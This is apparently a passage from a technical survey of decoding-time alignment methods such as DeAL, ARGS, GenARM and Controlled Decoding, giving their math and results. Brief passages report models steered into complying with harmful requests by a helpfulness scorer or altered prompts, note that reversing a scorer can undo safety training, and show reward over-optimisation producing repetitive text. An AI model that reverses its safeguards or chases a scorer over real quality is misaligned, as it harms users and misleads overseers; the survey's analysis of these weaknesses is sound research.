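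Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to the list of candidates. These models tend to write long summaries unless prompted to be brief, so the five most probable tokens rarely include the start of a good short one. The scorer then selects from bad options, and because it only counts words, it can't distinguish accurate short summaries from inaccurate ones.

This weakens the case for decoding-time alignment with private objectives, because a user who keeps an objective secret may have to leave it out of the prompt. The summaries suggest that leaving it out can make results worse. Falcon met the limit less often and made more factual errors without the instruction, though MPT's results declined much less.

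Adding DeAL to a prompt that states the limit seems safer. Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in faithfulness, relevance or coherence between the prompt alone and the prompt with DeAL, but the test may have been too weak to detect one. All nine of MPT's quality scores match averages over 29 summaries, so people probably rated about that many rather than all 176. If so, Falcon's faithfulness scores of 0.79 and 0.72 would be 23 and 21 summaries out of 29. The fall to 0.48 would be a fall to 14, which is harder to attribute to chance.

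Huang and colleagues also had ChatGPT-3.5 rate the summaries, but its agreement with the human raters was very low, at 0.127 for Falcon and 0.115 for MPT. It rated nearly every summary as highly factual, even in the condition where people found about half of Falcon's summaries unfaithful. If they had used only this automatic judge, they would have missed the method's main drawback, which is that it can make summaries less faithful.

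### Harmless and helpful answers

For the remaining experiments, Huang and colleagues trained three small reward models. Each started from OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model more than 50 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model that the reward models steer. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired chatbot answers with human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. One reward model was trained on the harmlessness pairs, one on the helpfulness pairs, and a joint one on both.

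They used MPT-7B-instruct as the base model and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF and from HarmfulQ, a set of questions that all ask for harmful answers. The reward models were not trained on HarmfulQ. Human annotators labelled the answers, so the results don't depend on scores from the reward models that guided decoding. The table gives the share of answers that the annotators considered harmless or helpful.

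| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Beam search, harmlessness reranking | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Beam search, helpfulness reranking | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DeAL, harmlessness model | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeAL, helpfulness model | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
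| DeAL, joint model | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

DeAL's outputs followed whatever the scorer rewarded, including unwanted behavior. The harmlessness scorer eliminated harmful answers on HarmfulQ but made answers less helpful than the base model's. The helpfulness scorer led to the most helpful answers but also made the base model comply with more of the harmful requests. The joint scorer matched the harmlessness scorer on HarmfulQ and doubled the base model's share of helpful answers.

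The main text doesn't state how many prompts the annotators judged, but every share in this table is a rounded multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 prompts per set. If so, the joint model produced 30 harmless answers on HarmfulQ, compared with 19 for safety instructions, which is strong evidence of a real difference. On the HH-RLHF prompts, the counts are 20 and 13 for harmlessness. For helpfulness they are 20 and 18, which is no evidence of a real difference.

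Surprisingly, choosing the most harmless of the finished beam-search answers gave slightly worse results on HarmfulQ than not reranking at all. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that there may be no well-aligned answer left to choose by the end of generation, whereas DeAL can avoid a harmful answer from its first words. But beam search gives reranking little to choose from, because the surviving texts often differ by only a few words. Best-of-N draws independent samples, which are more varied, and it was the strongest decoding-time method in Chittepu and colleagues' later tests. Huang and colleagues don't compare DeAL with Best-of-N, so their results don't show how much of the gain requires scoring during generation.

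The printed examples also show that an answer can become harmless by becoming uninformative or false. When a user asked whether people with a particular sexual preference exist, the base model correctly said they do, but DeAL with the joint reward model answered "I don't think so." In another conversation, the model had started to play along with questions about whom it would kill, and DeAL ended this with a brief denial, which is clearly an improvement. The two answers have nearly the same wording, and a harmlessness label can't distinguish the sensible denial from the false one.

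### Mixing the two objectives

To see whether users can set the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness themselves, Huang and colleagues combined the separate models for each in different proportions. They used the same base model and test sets as before.

| Weight on harmlessness | Weight on helpfulness | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
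| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

(The paper prints the weights in the fourth row as 0.25 and 0.50. This is probably a misprint, because its appendix uses 0.25 and 0.75.)

Each increase in the weight on helpfulness makes responses more helpful, while harmlessness falls or stays level. Users can therefore adjust the balance without any training, whereas RLHF builds it into the model's parameters.

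Yet the joint reward model did better than any of these mixtures, scoring 1.00 on HarmfulQ and 0.67 on helpfulness. The mixture with the same helpfulness score reached only 0.43 on HarmfulQ, and the mixtures with the same HarmfulQ score reached at most 0.34 on helpfulness. Huang and colleagues describe the joint model as one particular choice of balance, but on these figures it also achieves a better combination than the weighted sum can.

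A likely reason is that a fixed weight can't suit every prompt. Suppose a harmful request has two possible answers that the base model finds equally probable. The scorers give the compliant answer 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and the refusal 0.2 and 0.9. With a weight $w$ on harmlessness and $1-w$ on helpfulness, the refusal wins when

$$0.2+0.7w>0.9-0.8w$$

which means any $w$ above about 0.47. If the compliant answer to a second request looks less dangerous and scores 0.5 for harmlessness, the same calculation requires $w$ above about 0.64. A user who sets $w$ to 0.5 blocks the first answer and lets the second through. Raising $w$ to 0.7 blocks both, but it also pushes ordinary answers towards caution. A joint model can learn from examples that a refusal is right for one prompt and a detailed answer for another, though the experiments don't test whether this explains its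 advantage.

The paper's examples fit this account. When a user asked how to buy stolen goods, the model listed places to look if all the weight was on helpfulness. With a quarter of the weight on harmlessness, it still listed sources but added a warning. With half, the answer became "It is illegal to buy stolen goods." For another harmful question, the model stopped giving harmful content only when harmlessness had at least three quarters of the weight.

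### Combining DeAL with RLHF

Huang and colleagues also compared DeAL with RLHF, using the same joint reward model for both. They switched to the smaller Dolly-v2-3B because of limited computing power. They dropped the HH-RLHF harmlessness prompts because these mix harmful and ordinary requests, which makes the results hard to interpret.

| Method | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|
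| Base model | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| DeAL, harmlessness model | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| DeAL, helpfulness model | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| DeAL, joint model | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| RLHF, joint model | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| RLHF + DeAL | 0.93 | 0.70 |

On HarmfulQ, DeAL with the joint model scored 0.83 and RLHF scored 0.80. If there were about 30 prompts, DeAL gave 25 harmless answers and RLHF gave 24, so the two methods performed about equally well. RLHF gave more helpful answers, about 21 to DeAL's 16. These results favour RLHF when the objective is fixed and the developer knows it in advance.

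Using DeAL and RLHF together raised the harmless share to 0.93, or about 28 out of 30. Huang and colleagues write that the combination outperforms all other methods on both test sets, but on helpfulness it only ties with RLHF alone. Its gain in harmlessness over RLHF alone is about four answers, which could easily be chance.

There is still good reason to expect that combining DeAL with a prompt or RLHF will help. DeAL can only choose from the tokens that the base model ranks highly. A prompt or RLHF moves better openings into that short list, and the scorer then rejects some of the bad choices the model would still have made. The ten-word instruction helped with summaries for the same reason, and the summaries are the better evidence. Over 176 articles, Falcon's rate of keeping to the limit was 0.16 with the prompt alone, 0.44 with DeAL alone, and 0.73 with both.

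DeAL may also help as a second layer of control when someone tries to get around a model's safety instructions. Huang and colleagues altered HarmfulQ prompts to push the model into complying, and found that only 20 per cent of answers were harmless with safety instructions, against 73 per cent with DeAL. They call this a preliminary test against a weak attack. They also warn that anyone with full control over decoding can reverse the scorer and so undo a model's safety training.

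### Longer answers

The tasks in these experiments have short outputs. A lookahead of 32 tokens usually reaches the end of a keyword sentence or a ten-word summary, so the scorer rates something close to the finished text. The chatbot answers in the appendix are also mostly one or two sentences long. The main text doesn't give the number of candidates or the lookahead length for the harmlessness and helpfulness tests.

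Current assistants often write hundreds of words, and the lookahead doesn't reach most of an answer that long. If the full answer has 500 tokens and the decoder is choosing the fiftieth, a 32-token lookahead gives the scorer about a sixth of it. Experiments in *TreeBoN* (2024), which proposes a different tree-search method, suggest that a reward model's rating at that stage is a poor predictor of its rating of the full answer. For answers of more than 128 tokens, the rating of the first third had little correlation with the rating of the whole, even when the first third ended at a natural break in meaning.

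DeAL may still work for long answers. The first sentence is often enough to show that an answer is harmful, and the HarmfulQ results suggest that a small reward model can recognise many harmful answers. Helpfulness is harder to judge early, because a thorough explanation and a poor one may begin in much the same way. A longer lookahead would give the scorer more of the answer to judge, but DeAL would have to generate the extra text for every candidate at every step.

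## Scoring every next token with ARGS

DeAL generates a trial continuation for every candidate, so that its reward model has something close to a finished answer to rate. ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) drops the lookahead and applies the reward model to the unfinished text as it stands. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, presented the method at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For a candidate token $v$ after the prefix $x$, the score is

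$$s(v)=\mathrm{LM}(v\mid x)+w\cdot r([x,v])$$

Here $\mathrm{LM}(v\mid x)$ is the base model's score for the token $v$, $r([x,v])$ is the reward model's rating of the prefix $x$ with $v$ added, and $w$ is a weight that the user sets. This is DeAL's rule with a lookahead of zero tokens.

The greedy version considers only the base model's $k$ most probable next tokens, as DeAL does, and appends the one with the highest score. The reward model has to rate $k$ texts at each step.

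The main experiments use $w=1.5$, so a one-point lead in rating offsets a competing token being about 4.5 times as likely under the base model.

The stochastic version draws a token at random from the same $k$ candidates, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(s(v)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau=1$ this gives

$$p(v)\;\propto\;p(v\mid x)\,\exp\big(w\cdot r([x,v])\big)$$

This matches the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $w=1/\beta$, except that ARGS uses the fragment's rating in place of the average over continuations.

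### What the experiments measured

Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, then trained the reward model starting from the fine-tuned model. The reward model picked the preferred answer in 74.58 per cent of held-out pairs. They set $w$ to 1.5 and $k$ to 10, which gave the best average reward on validation data, and limited answers to 128 new tokens.

| Decoding method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
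|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.12 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| ARGS, greedy | 6.87 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| ARGS, stochastic | 6.56 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Diversity is higher when a text repeats fewer of its own word sequences, and coherence measures how close the answer is in meaning to the prompt. The paper's headline result is that greedy ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56 per cent over greedy decoding. (The averages in the table give 19.9 per cent.)

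The difference of 1.14 points is a more informative measure of this gain than a percentage. Adding ten points to every rating would shrink the percentage gain to 7 per cent without changing any of the reward model's predictions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 1.14 points on one prompt corresponds to a 76 per cent chance that people prefer the ARGS answer.

That prediction comes from the reward model that steered the search, which is also the model used to measure average reward. A higher average therefore shows that the search found texts this model scores highly, but not whether they are better. As a separate check, Khanov and colleagues had GPT-4 score pairs of answers to 300 test prompts. ARGS won or tied against greedy decoding on 64.33 per cent of them. Against top-k sampling, the figure was only 54.33 per cent, although ARGS's lead in average reward is larger there. ARGS lost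 to top-k sampling on the other 137 prompts, so if at least 9 per cent of the comparisons were ties, it won no more often than it lost.

A second experiment compared ARGS with retraining, using smaller models and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for RLHF, reached 5.88 with the same reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached 5.65. GPT-4 rated ARGS's responses as good as or better than PPO's on 72.33 per cent of prompts.

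Average reward rises with the weight $w$ up to a point and then falls, and coherence also drops when $w$ is large. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours short-term reward. The same reward model rates both partial and finished answers, so disagreement between the model and people can't explain the fall in reward. At high weights, the model's ratings of partial answers must be poor predictors of its ratings of the finished ones.

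One of the paper's examples shows a related weakness at the standard settings. A user asks which materials to look for in a winter glove. With greedy decoding, the model only asks what the user means by "winter glove". With ARGS, it recommends leather, then adds seven consecutive sentences that begin "They are also", and calls the gloves durable three times in all. A scorer that slightly rewards each compliment could produce this repetition, though the paper doesn't print the token-by-token ratings.

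### The objection about unfinished answers

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, argue that a reward model trained on complete answers has no defined meaning on fragments. Bradley–Terry training compares the rating of a preferred answer with that of a rejected one, and nothing else enters the calculation. The rating of a complete answer can be written as a sum of contributions from its tokens, but training constrains only the total. Suppose a four-token answer should get a rating of 2. These three reward models fit the training data equally well:

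| Reward model | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Everything at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Erratic | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

If every answer follows the second pattern, ARGS gives the same output as the base model until the last token. If every answer follows the third, the ratings push the search in arbitrary directions. Rashid and colleagues prove more generally that a reward model trained on complete answers can give a fragment any rating.

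The theorem shows only what training permits, and a real reward model may behave much better. A network that has learned to rate finished answers lower when they contain insults will probably do the same for fragments. ARGS also raised the ratings of finished answers, which would be unlikely if the ratings of fragments were arbitrary. How badly these ratings mislead the search therefore has to be measured experimentally.

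Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the rest, in equal groups, to 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their length. Two people then picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80 per cent of the whole pairs, but on only 50, 43 and 50 per cent at the three shorter lengths, no better than chance. This result is only suggestive, because each length had about ten pairs before ties were removed. People may also find half a summary hard to judge, which would lower the agreement even if the reward model were sound.

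The original tests of ARGS stopped at 128 tokens. When *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) ran the method on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions, ARGS often produced gibberish as the answers grew longer.

### Reward models trained on partial answers

The most direct remedy is to train on fragments. Rashid and colleagues cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length $i$ and let each fragment inherit its answer's label:

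$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{w}_{1:i})-r(x,y^{l}_{1:i})\big)$$

Here $y^w$ is the preferred answer, $y^l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The inherited label is rough, because a rejected answer may have a good opening, but such errors average out over many pairs. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two ratings gives the probability that the first fragment belongs to the preferred answer. A fragment's rating is therefore defined, and it depends on how the answers in the dataset continue.

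Rashid and colleagues' decoder, PARGS, adds this rating to the log probabilities of the ten most probable tokens and samples from the result. PARGS in effect targets a different RLHF solution for each prefix length, so its output doesn't follow any single one. They consider this a necessary trade-off, because matching a single solution exactly would require summing over all continuations.

They evaluated the outputs with a different reward model, trained on complete texts. The table gives the average rating over 100 samples per task. The last column is the probability of a result at least this favourable to PARGS if the two methods were equally good.

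| Task | ARGS | PARGS | Best-of-10 | p-value, PARGS against ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 large | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 0.000005 |
| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| UltraFeedback instructions, Zephyr-7B | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 | 0.04 |

Training on fragments clearly helped with summaries. Some of that gain comes from sampling, since greedy PARGS, the fairer comparison with ARGS, scored 2.06. On dialogue there is no good evidence of a difference. GPT-4's judgements were similar. It preferred PARGS to ARGS on 73 per cent of summaries, but on dialogue PARGS won 49 per cent of comparisons and lost 40 per cent. Best-of-10, which never rates a fragment, did much better than PARGS on both dialogue and instructions.

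A value function trained on the base model's own continuations can also give fragments a meaningful score. Rashid and colleagues point out that such a function needs retraining for each new base model, whereas they train theirs on preference data alone.

### A reward for every token with GenARM

GenARM changes the form of the reward model. The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward for an answer is the log probability that $\pi_r$ assigns to it:

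$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Xu and colleagues train it on ordinary preference pairs so that the sum is higher for the preferred answer. The decoder then samples from

$$\tilde p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

One run of $\pi_r$ gives a reward for every token in the vocabulary, so the decoder doesn't need to shortlist candidates or rate each one separately.

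This form removes much of the freedom in the four-token example, because probabilities must sum to one. The rewards of all complete answers determine $\pi_r$, including its probability for every next token. The form doesn't restrict which preferences the reward model can represent. Xu and colleagues prove that subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt turns any reward function into a log probability, and the constant doesn't change comparisons between answers.

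Their theorem is about whole texts, however, and the token-by-token rule is still an approximation. An invented example with two-token texts and $\beta=1$ shows the gap:

| Text | Base-model probability | $e^{r}$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, then a rare ending | 0.005 | 9 |
| A, then the usual ending | 0.495 | 1 |
| B, then one ending | 0.25 | 3 |
| B, then another ending | 0.25 | 3 |

The exact solution weights each $e^r$ by the probability of the text. This gives 0.54 for A and 1.5 for B, so it starts with A 26 per cent of the time. A perfectly trained $\pi_r$ weights every ending equally, however unlikely the base model is to write it. It gives A 10 of the 16 points in the last column, and GenARM starts with A about 63 per cent of the time. The excellent ending raises A's score, even though the base model almost never writes it.

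In experiments, GenARM did much better than ARGS. Xu and colleagues used the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and the reward model from the ARGS experiments, and had GPT-4 compare answers to 300 HH-RLHF prompts:

| Comparison | Win (%) | Tie (%) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS against DPO | 24 | 5 | 71 |
| GenARM against DPO | 48 | 7 | 45 |
| GenARM against ARGS | 65 | 8 | 26 |

GenARM was about level with DPO, while ARGS lost heavily to DPO. In the earlier Stanford Human Preferences result, ARGS had a higher average reward than DPO, but that average came from the same reward model that steered ARGS.

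A small reward model can also steer a large base model. On AlpacaEval 2, Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to steer models of up to 70 billion parameters. At the largest size, GenARM achieved more than 70 per cent of the win-rate gain that DPO achieved by retraining the whole model. It also did better than best-of-16 with a conventional 7-billion-parameter reward model.

To balance several objectives, the decoder multiplies in one $\pi_r$ per objective, each raised to its own exponent. With separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, this method performed about as well as reinforcement learning, which has to train a new model for each balance. *PARM* (2025) replaces the separate reward models with a single one that adjusts to the user's weights, and *UniARM* (2026) continues this work.

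### Weak-to-strong search

A developer who has tuned a model on preferences already has a per-token scorer. Solving the RLHF formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before tuning and $\pi^*$ is the ideal tuned model. The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it can be ignored. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, compute this ratio from two small models and use it to steer a large one.

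The ratio also has a meaning for fragments:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\Big|\;y_{\le t}\right]$$

The right-hand side includes the average over continuations, which ARGS leaves out. In the example with A and B, the ideal tuned model starts with A 26 per cent of the time and the untuned one 50 per cent, so the ratio is 0.53 for A and 1.47 for B, which correctly favours B. This assumes that tuning reached the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. The average is also over the small model's continuations, and the large model may finish the same text differently.

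Zhou and colleagues apply the ratio after each chunk of $L$ tokens rather than after each token. Their search keeps $W$ partial texts and has the large model sample $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens for each. It then keeps the $W$ texts with the highest ratio and repeats. With a single partial text and chunks long enough to finish the answer, the search is best-of-N. Because the large model only has to produce text, the method works when the models have different vocabularies, and even with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

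In the first experiments, a tuned and an untuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters steered models as large as Llama-3-8B. The preference data came from a known "gold" reward function, so Zhou and colleagues could measure success exactly. On summaries, their search beat both best-of-16 and emulated fine-tuning (EFT), which adds the log ratio to the large model's log probabilities at every token. On positive movie reviews, EFT did better when the models shared a vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues suggest that sentiment needs only small changes of wording, such as replacing "hate" with "love", while summaries need changes to longer stretches of text.

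Zhou and colleagues used existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models to guide larger models on the AlpacaEval 2 instructions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 34.4 to 37.9 per cent. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which they could reach only through a commercial interface, rose from 16.0 to 20.1 per cent. The small models win only about 10 per cent of the time, so the large models improved with help from much weaker ones. The gains are modest, and GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge.

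### Alignment-Aware Decoding

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (AAD), published at ICML in 2026, uses the same ratio to steer the tuned model itself. A tuned model keeps some of the biases it had before tuning. Suppose the original model gives the worse of two answers 20 times the probability of the better one, the better answer's reward is one point higher, and $\beta=0.5$. Ideal tuning multiplies the better answer's odds by $e^2\approx7.4$, so the worse answer is still 2.7 times as likely. Dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the original model's removes this bias.

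At each step, AAD discards every token whose probability under the tuned model is less than a tenth of the top token's. It then picks the remaining token whose probability rose by the largest factor during tuning. In this invented case, the cut-off is 0.04:

| Token | Before tuning | After tuning | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 | greedy decoding picks it |
| Y | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 | AAD picks it |
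| Z | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | below the cut-off |

The cut-off matters because a tiny absolute change in a rare token's probability can produce a huge ratio. According to the paper, decoding by the ratio alone typically produces degenerate text.

The main experiments covered six preference datasets and four models. The DPO training used 10 per cent of the preference data, and a reward model trained on much more data scored the answers. AAD had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations, ahead of greedy decoding, best-of-2 and a version of EFT. These models had been tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers tuned all the weights instead, AAD's lead narrowed, and EFT scored higher than AAD in three of 12 combinations.

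People also preferred AAD's answers. In 502 comparisons by 40 raters, AAD won 58.7 per cent of those against greedy decoding of the tuned model and 73.5 per cent of those against best-of-2. If the comparisons were divided equally among the four baselines, the 58.7 per cent comes from about 125 judgements and is only just distinguishable from 50 per cent. The evidence is stronger for OLMo-2, a family of openly released models. On 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, picked AAD over greedy decoding 71.5 per cent of the time for the model with 7 billion parameters and 75.2 per cent for the one with 13 billion.

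AAD still requires preference tuning, because it needs both a DPO-trained model and a copy from before that training. Results with PPO-trained models were mixed. AAD also works best with very little search. When the researchers replaced the token-by-token choice with beam search over the same ratio, scores fell rapidly as the beam widened. Wider beams helped only after the researchers made the decoder ignore the ratio wherever the next token was already predictable.

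## Learning to predict the final score with Controlled Decoding

Controlled Decoding (CD) trains in advance a value function, which its developers call a prefix scorer. The decoder then doesn't have to generate trial continuations or apply a reward model to a partial answer, where its rating may be meaningless. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) developed the method at Google and presented it at ICML in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, after releasing a first version in October 2023.

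### Reward minus a penalty, one token at a time

For CD, the value of a prefix is its average final reward under the base model:

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\mid y_{\le t}\big]$$

At each step, the decoder wants the next-token distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[V(x,y_{\le t})\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

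The weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra reward justifies a given drift from the base model. RLHF's objective applies to whole answers, whereas CD's covers a single token and assumes that the base model takes over afterwards. Its solution is

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{1}{Z}\;p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;e^{\lambda V(x,y_{\le t})}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $J(\pi)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The decoder can't change $Z$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so this is the only maximum. At $\lambda=0$ the result is the base model. The stochastic version of ARGS samples from a distribution of the same form, but with a reward model's rating of the fragment in place of the predicted final score.

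### Two ways to train the prefix scorer

If the base model completes a prefix A with an answer that scores 0 half the time and one that scores 4 the other half, the value of A is the average, 2. The scorer has to learn this value from examples.

CD-FUDGE adapts FUDGE, a decoding method that Yang and Klein introduced in 2021. The base model writes an answer to each training prompt, the reward model rates it, and every prefix of the answer gets that final rating as its label. Training reduces the squared error:

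$$\mathcal{L}_F=\tfrac12\sum_t\big(V_\theta(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The label for A is either 0 or 4, but predicting the mean label, 2, gives the smallest average squared error. The scorer therefore learns to predict 2 if it sees enough examples. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this training converges to the right values if the base model wrote the training answers and certain technical conditions hold.

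CD-Q, their own method, replaces the final rating with a target computed one token ahead:

$$v_t=\begin{cases}\sum_z p(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V_\theta(x,y_{\le t},z) & \text{if the answer continues}\\ r(x,y_{\le t}) & \text{if the answer has ended}\end{cases}$$

The scorer's prediction for a prefix should equal the average of its predictions after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Correct values therefore spread backwards from the ends of answers. For example, if the token after A is equally likely to make the answer worth 0 or 4, the target for A becomes 2 once the scorer has learned those two values.

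CD-Q can learn from answers that the base model didn't write, because the target averages over the base model's next tokens rather than those in the dataset. But training requires access to the base model's probabilities. The targets also depend on the scorer's own predictions, so an early error can spread to other prefixes.

### Reweighting tokens or choosing blocks

When used tokenwise, the scorer gives a value for every possible next token in one call. The decoder multiplies each value by $\lambda$, adds the product to the token's log probability, and samples from the result.

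Blockwise best-of-K works like weak-to-strong search with a single partial text, except that the prefix scorer rates the continuations. In each round, the base model samples $K$ independent continuations of $M$ tokens, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest predicted value. It stops when it keeps a continuation that ends the answer.

If $M$ is at least the length of the longest answer, there is only one round. The value of a finished answer is its reward, so the procedure is then best-of-N with $K$ answers. In practice, a learned scorer only approximates the reward, so the match is exact only if the decoder ranks finished answers with the reward model itself.

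With shorter blocks, the decoder chooses more often. For a 256-token answer, sampling four continuations for each 32-token block generates 1,024 tokens in total, the same as best-of-4, but the decoder makes eight choices instead of one. The user can also read the first block after one round, whereas best-of-K has to finish all K answers before it returns one.

Blockwise decoding doesn't solve the KL objective. It doesn't use $\lambda$, and the strength of the steering depends on $K$ and $M$ instead. Mudgal and colleagues justify the method with earlier findings that best-of-$K$ achieves more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence.

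### How CD compared with retraining and best-of-K

The base model in most experiments was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and the prefix scorers started from it too. Mudgal and colleagues tested three rewards. One was the length of replies to Reddit conversations, which a program can measure without error. The other two came from reward models trained on human preferences, one for helpfulness and harmlessness (from HH-RLHF) and one for summaries of Reddit posts. For these two, the researchers used the much larger PaLM 2-L to measure how often each method's output beat the base model's.

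The Controlled Decoding paper plotted length or win rate against KL divergence from the original model. A better method achieves a greater length or higher win rate at the same divergence. The paper focused on divergences below 10, because models show clear signs of over-optimisation beyond that. The baselines that retrain the model were PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with different regularisation.

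| Method | Length | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD, tokenwise | better than DPO and IPO | little improvement over the baselines | not tested |
| CD-FUDGE, blockwise | well below blockwise CD-Q | large gain, but below best-of-K | not tested |
| CD-Q, blockwise | level with best-of-K | far better than PPO and IPO, but below best-of-K | better than IPO, but below best-of-K |

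In the length experiment, blockwise CD-Q with $K=6$ produced responses about as long as those from best-of-50, at about the same KL divergence. CD-FUDGE's length predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect this is why its blockwise version did poorly.

The results for human preferences are less favourable to CD. Neither blockwise version matched best-of-K, even though the comparison used an upper bound on the KL divergence of both. One reason may be that the prefix scorers are less accurate than the reward model. Given pairs of complete answers from the HH-RLHF test set, the reward model picked the one that people preferred 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for CD-FUDGE and 63.1 per cent for CD-Q. The prefix scorers were trained on this reward model's ratings, but they lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing, even on complete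 answers. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the loss to noisy training data. Best-of-K avoids it by using the reward model directly.

Longer blocks gave a better win rate for the same KL divergence, up to 32 tokens, the longest length tested. This is also consistent with the scorer being noisy, since longer blocks mean fewer decisions based on its predictions.

Part of the gain in helpfulness and harmlessness may come from longer answers. Steering for the helpfulness and harmlessness reward alone made answers longer, and the win rate fell when the researchers also penalized length during decoding. A decoder can combine rewards in this way without retraining, as in DeAL.

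A prefix scorer can also steer a model it wasn't trained with. The CD-Q scorer trained with PaLM 2-XXS worked about as well as best-of-K on the larger PaLM 2-S for length, and on PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. This is evidence against Rashid and colleagues' objection that value functions need retraining for each new base model. However, all these models belong to one family, so the result doesn't show that a scorer would transfer between unrelated models.

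The same scorer also improved a DPO-tuned model without retraining. At a total KL divergence of about 5, half of it from DPO, this combination with $K=8$ did about as well as blockwise CD-Q alone with $K=32$. The combination had no advantage over DPO with best-of-K when both used $K=4$.

### Why the average reward can mislead

CD's tokenwise rule solves its own objective exactly, but it doesn't in general solve RLHF's. For RLHF's objective with KL strength $\beta$, the decoder needs a different quantity, the soft value:

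$$V_\beta(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\Big|\;y_{\le t}\right]$$

Multiplying each token's probability by $\exp(V_\beta/\beta)$ gives the exact next-token distribution. CD with $\lambda=1/\beta$ multiplies by $\exp(V/\beta)$ instead, so it averages the final score before taking the exponential. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some simple problems CD either fails to maximise the reward or drifts too far from the base model.

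Compare prefix A with a prefix B that always leads to a reward of 3, and set $\beta=1$:

| Prefix | Possible rewards | Average | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 4, equally likely | 2 | $\log\frac{e^0+e^4}{2}\approx3.33$ |
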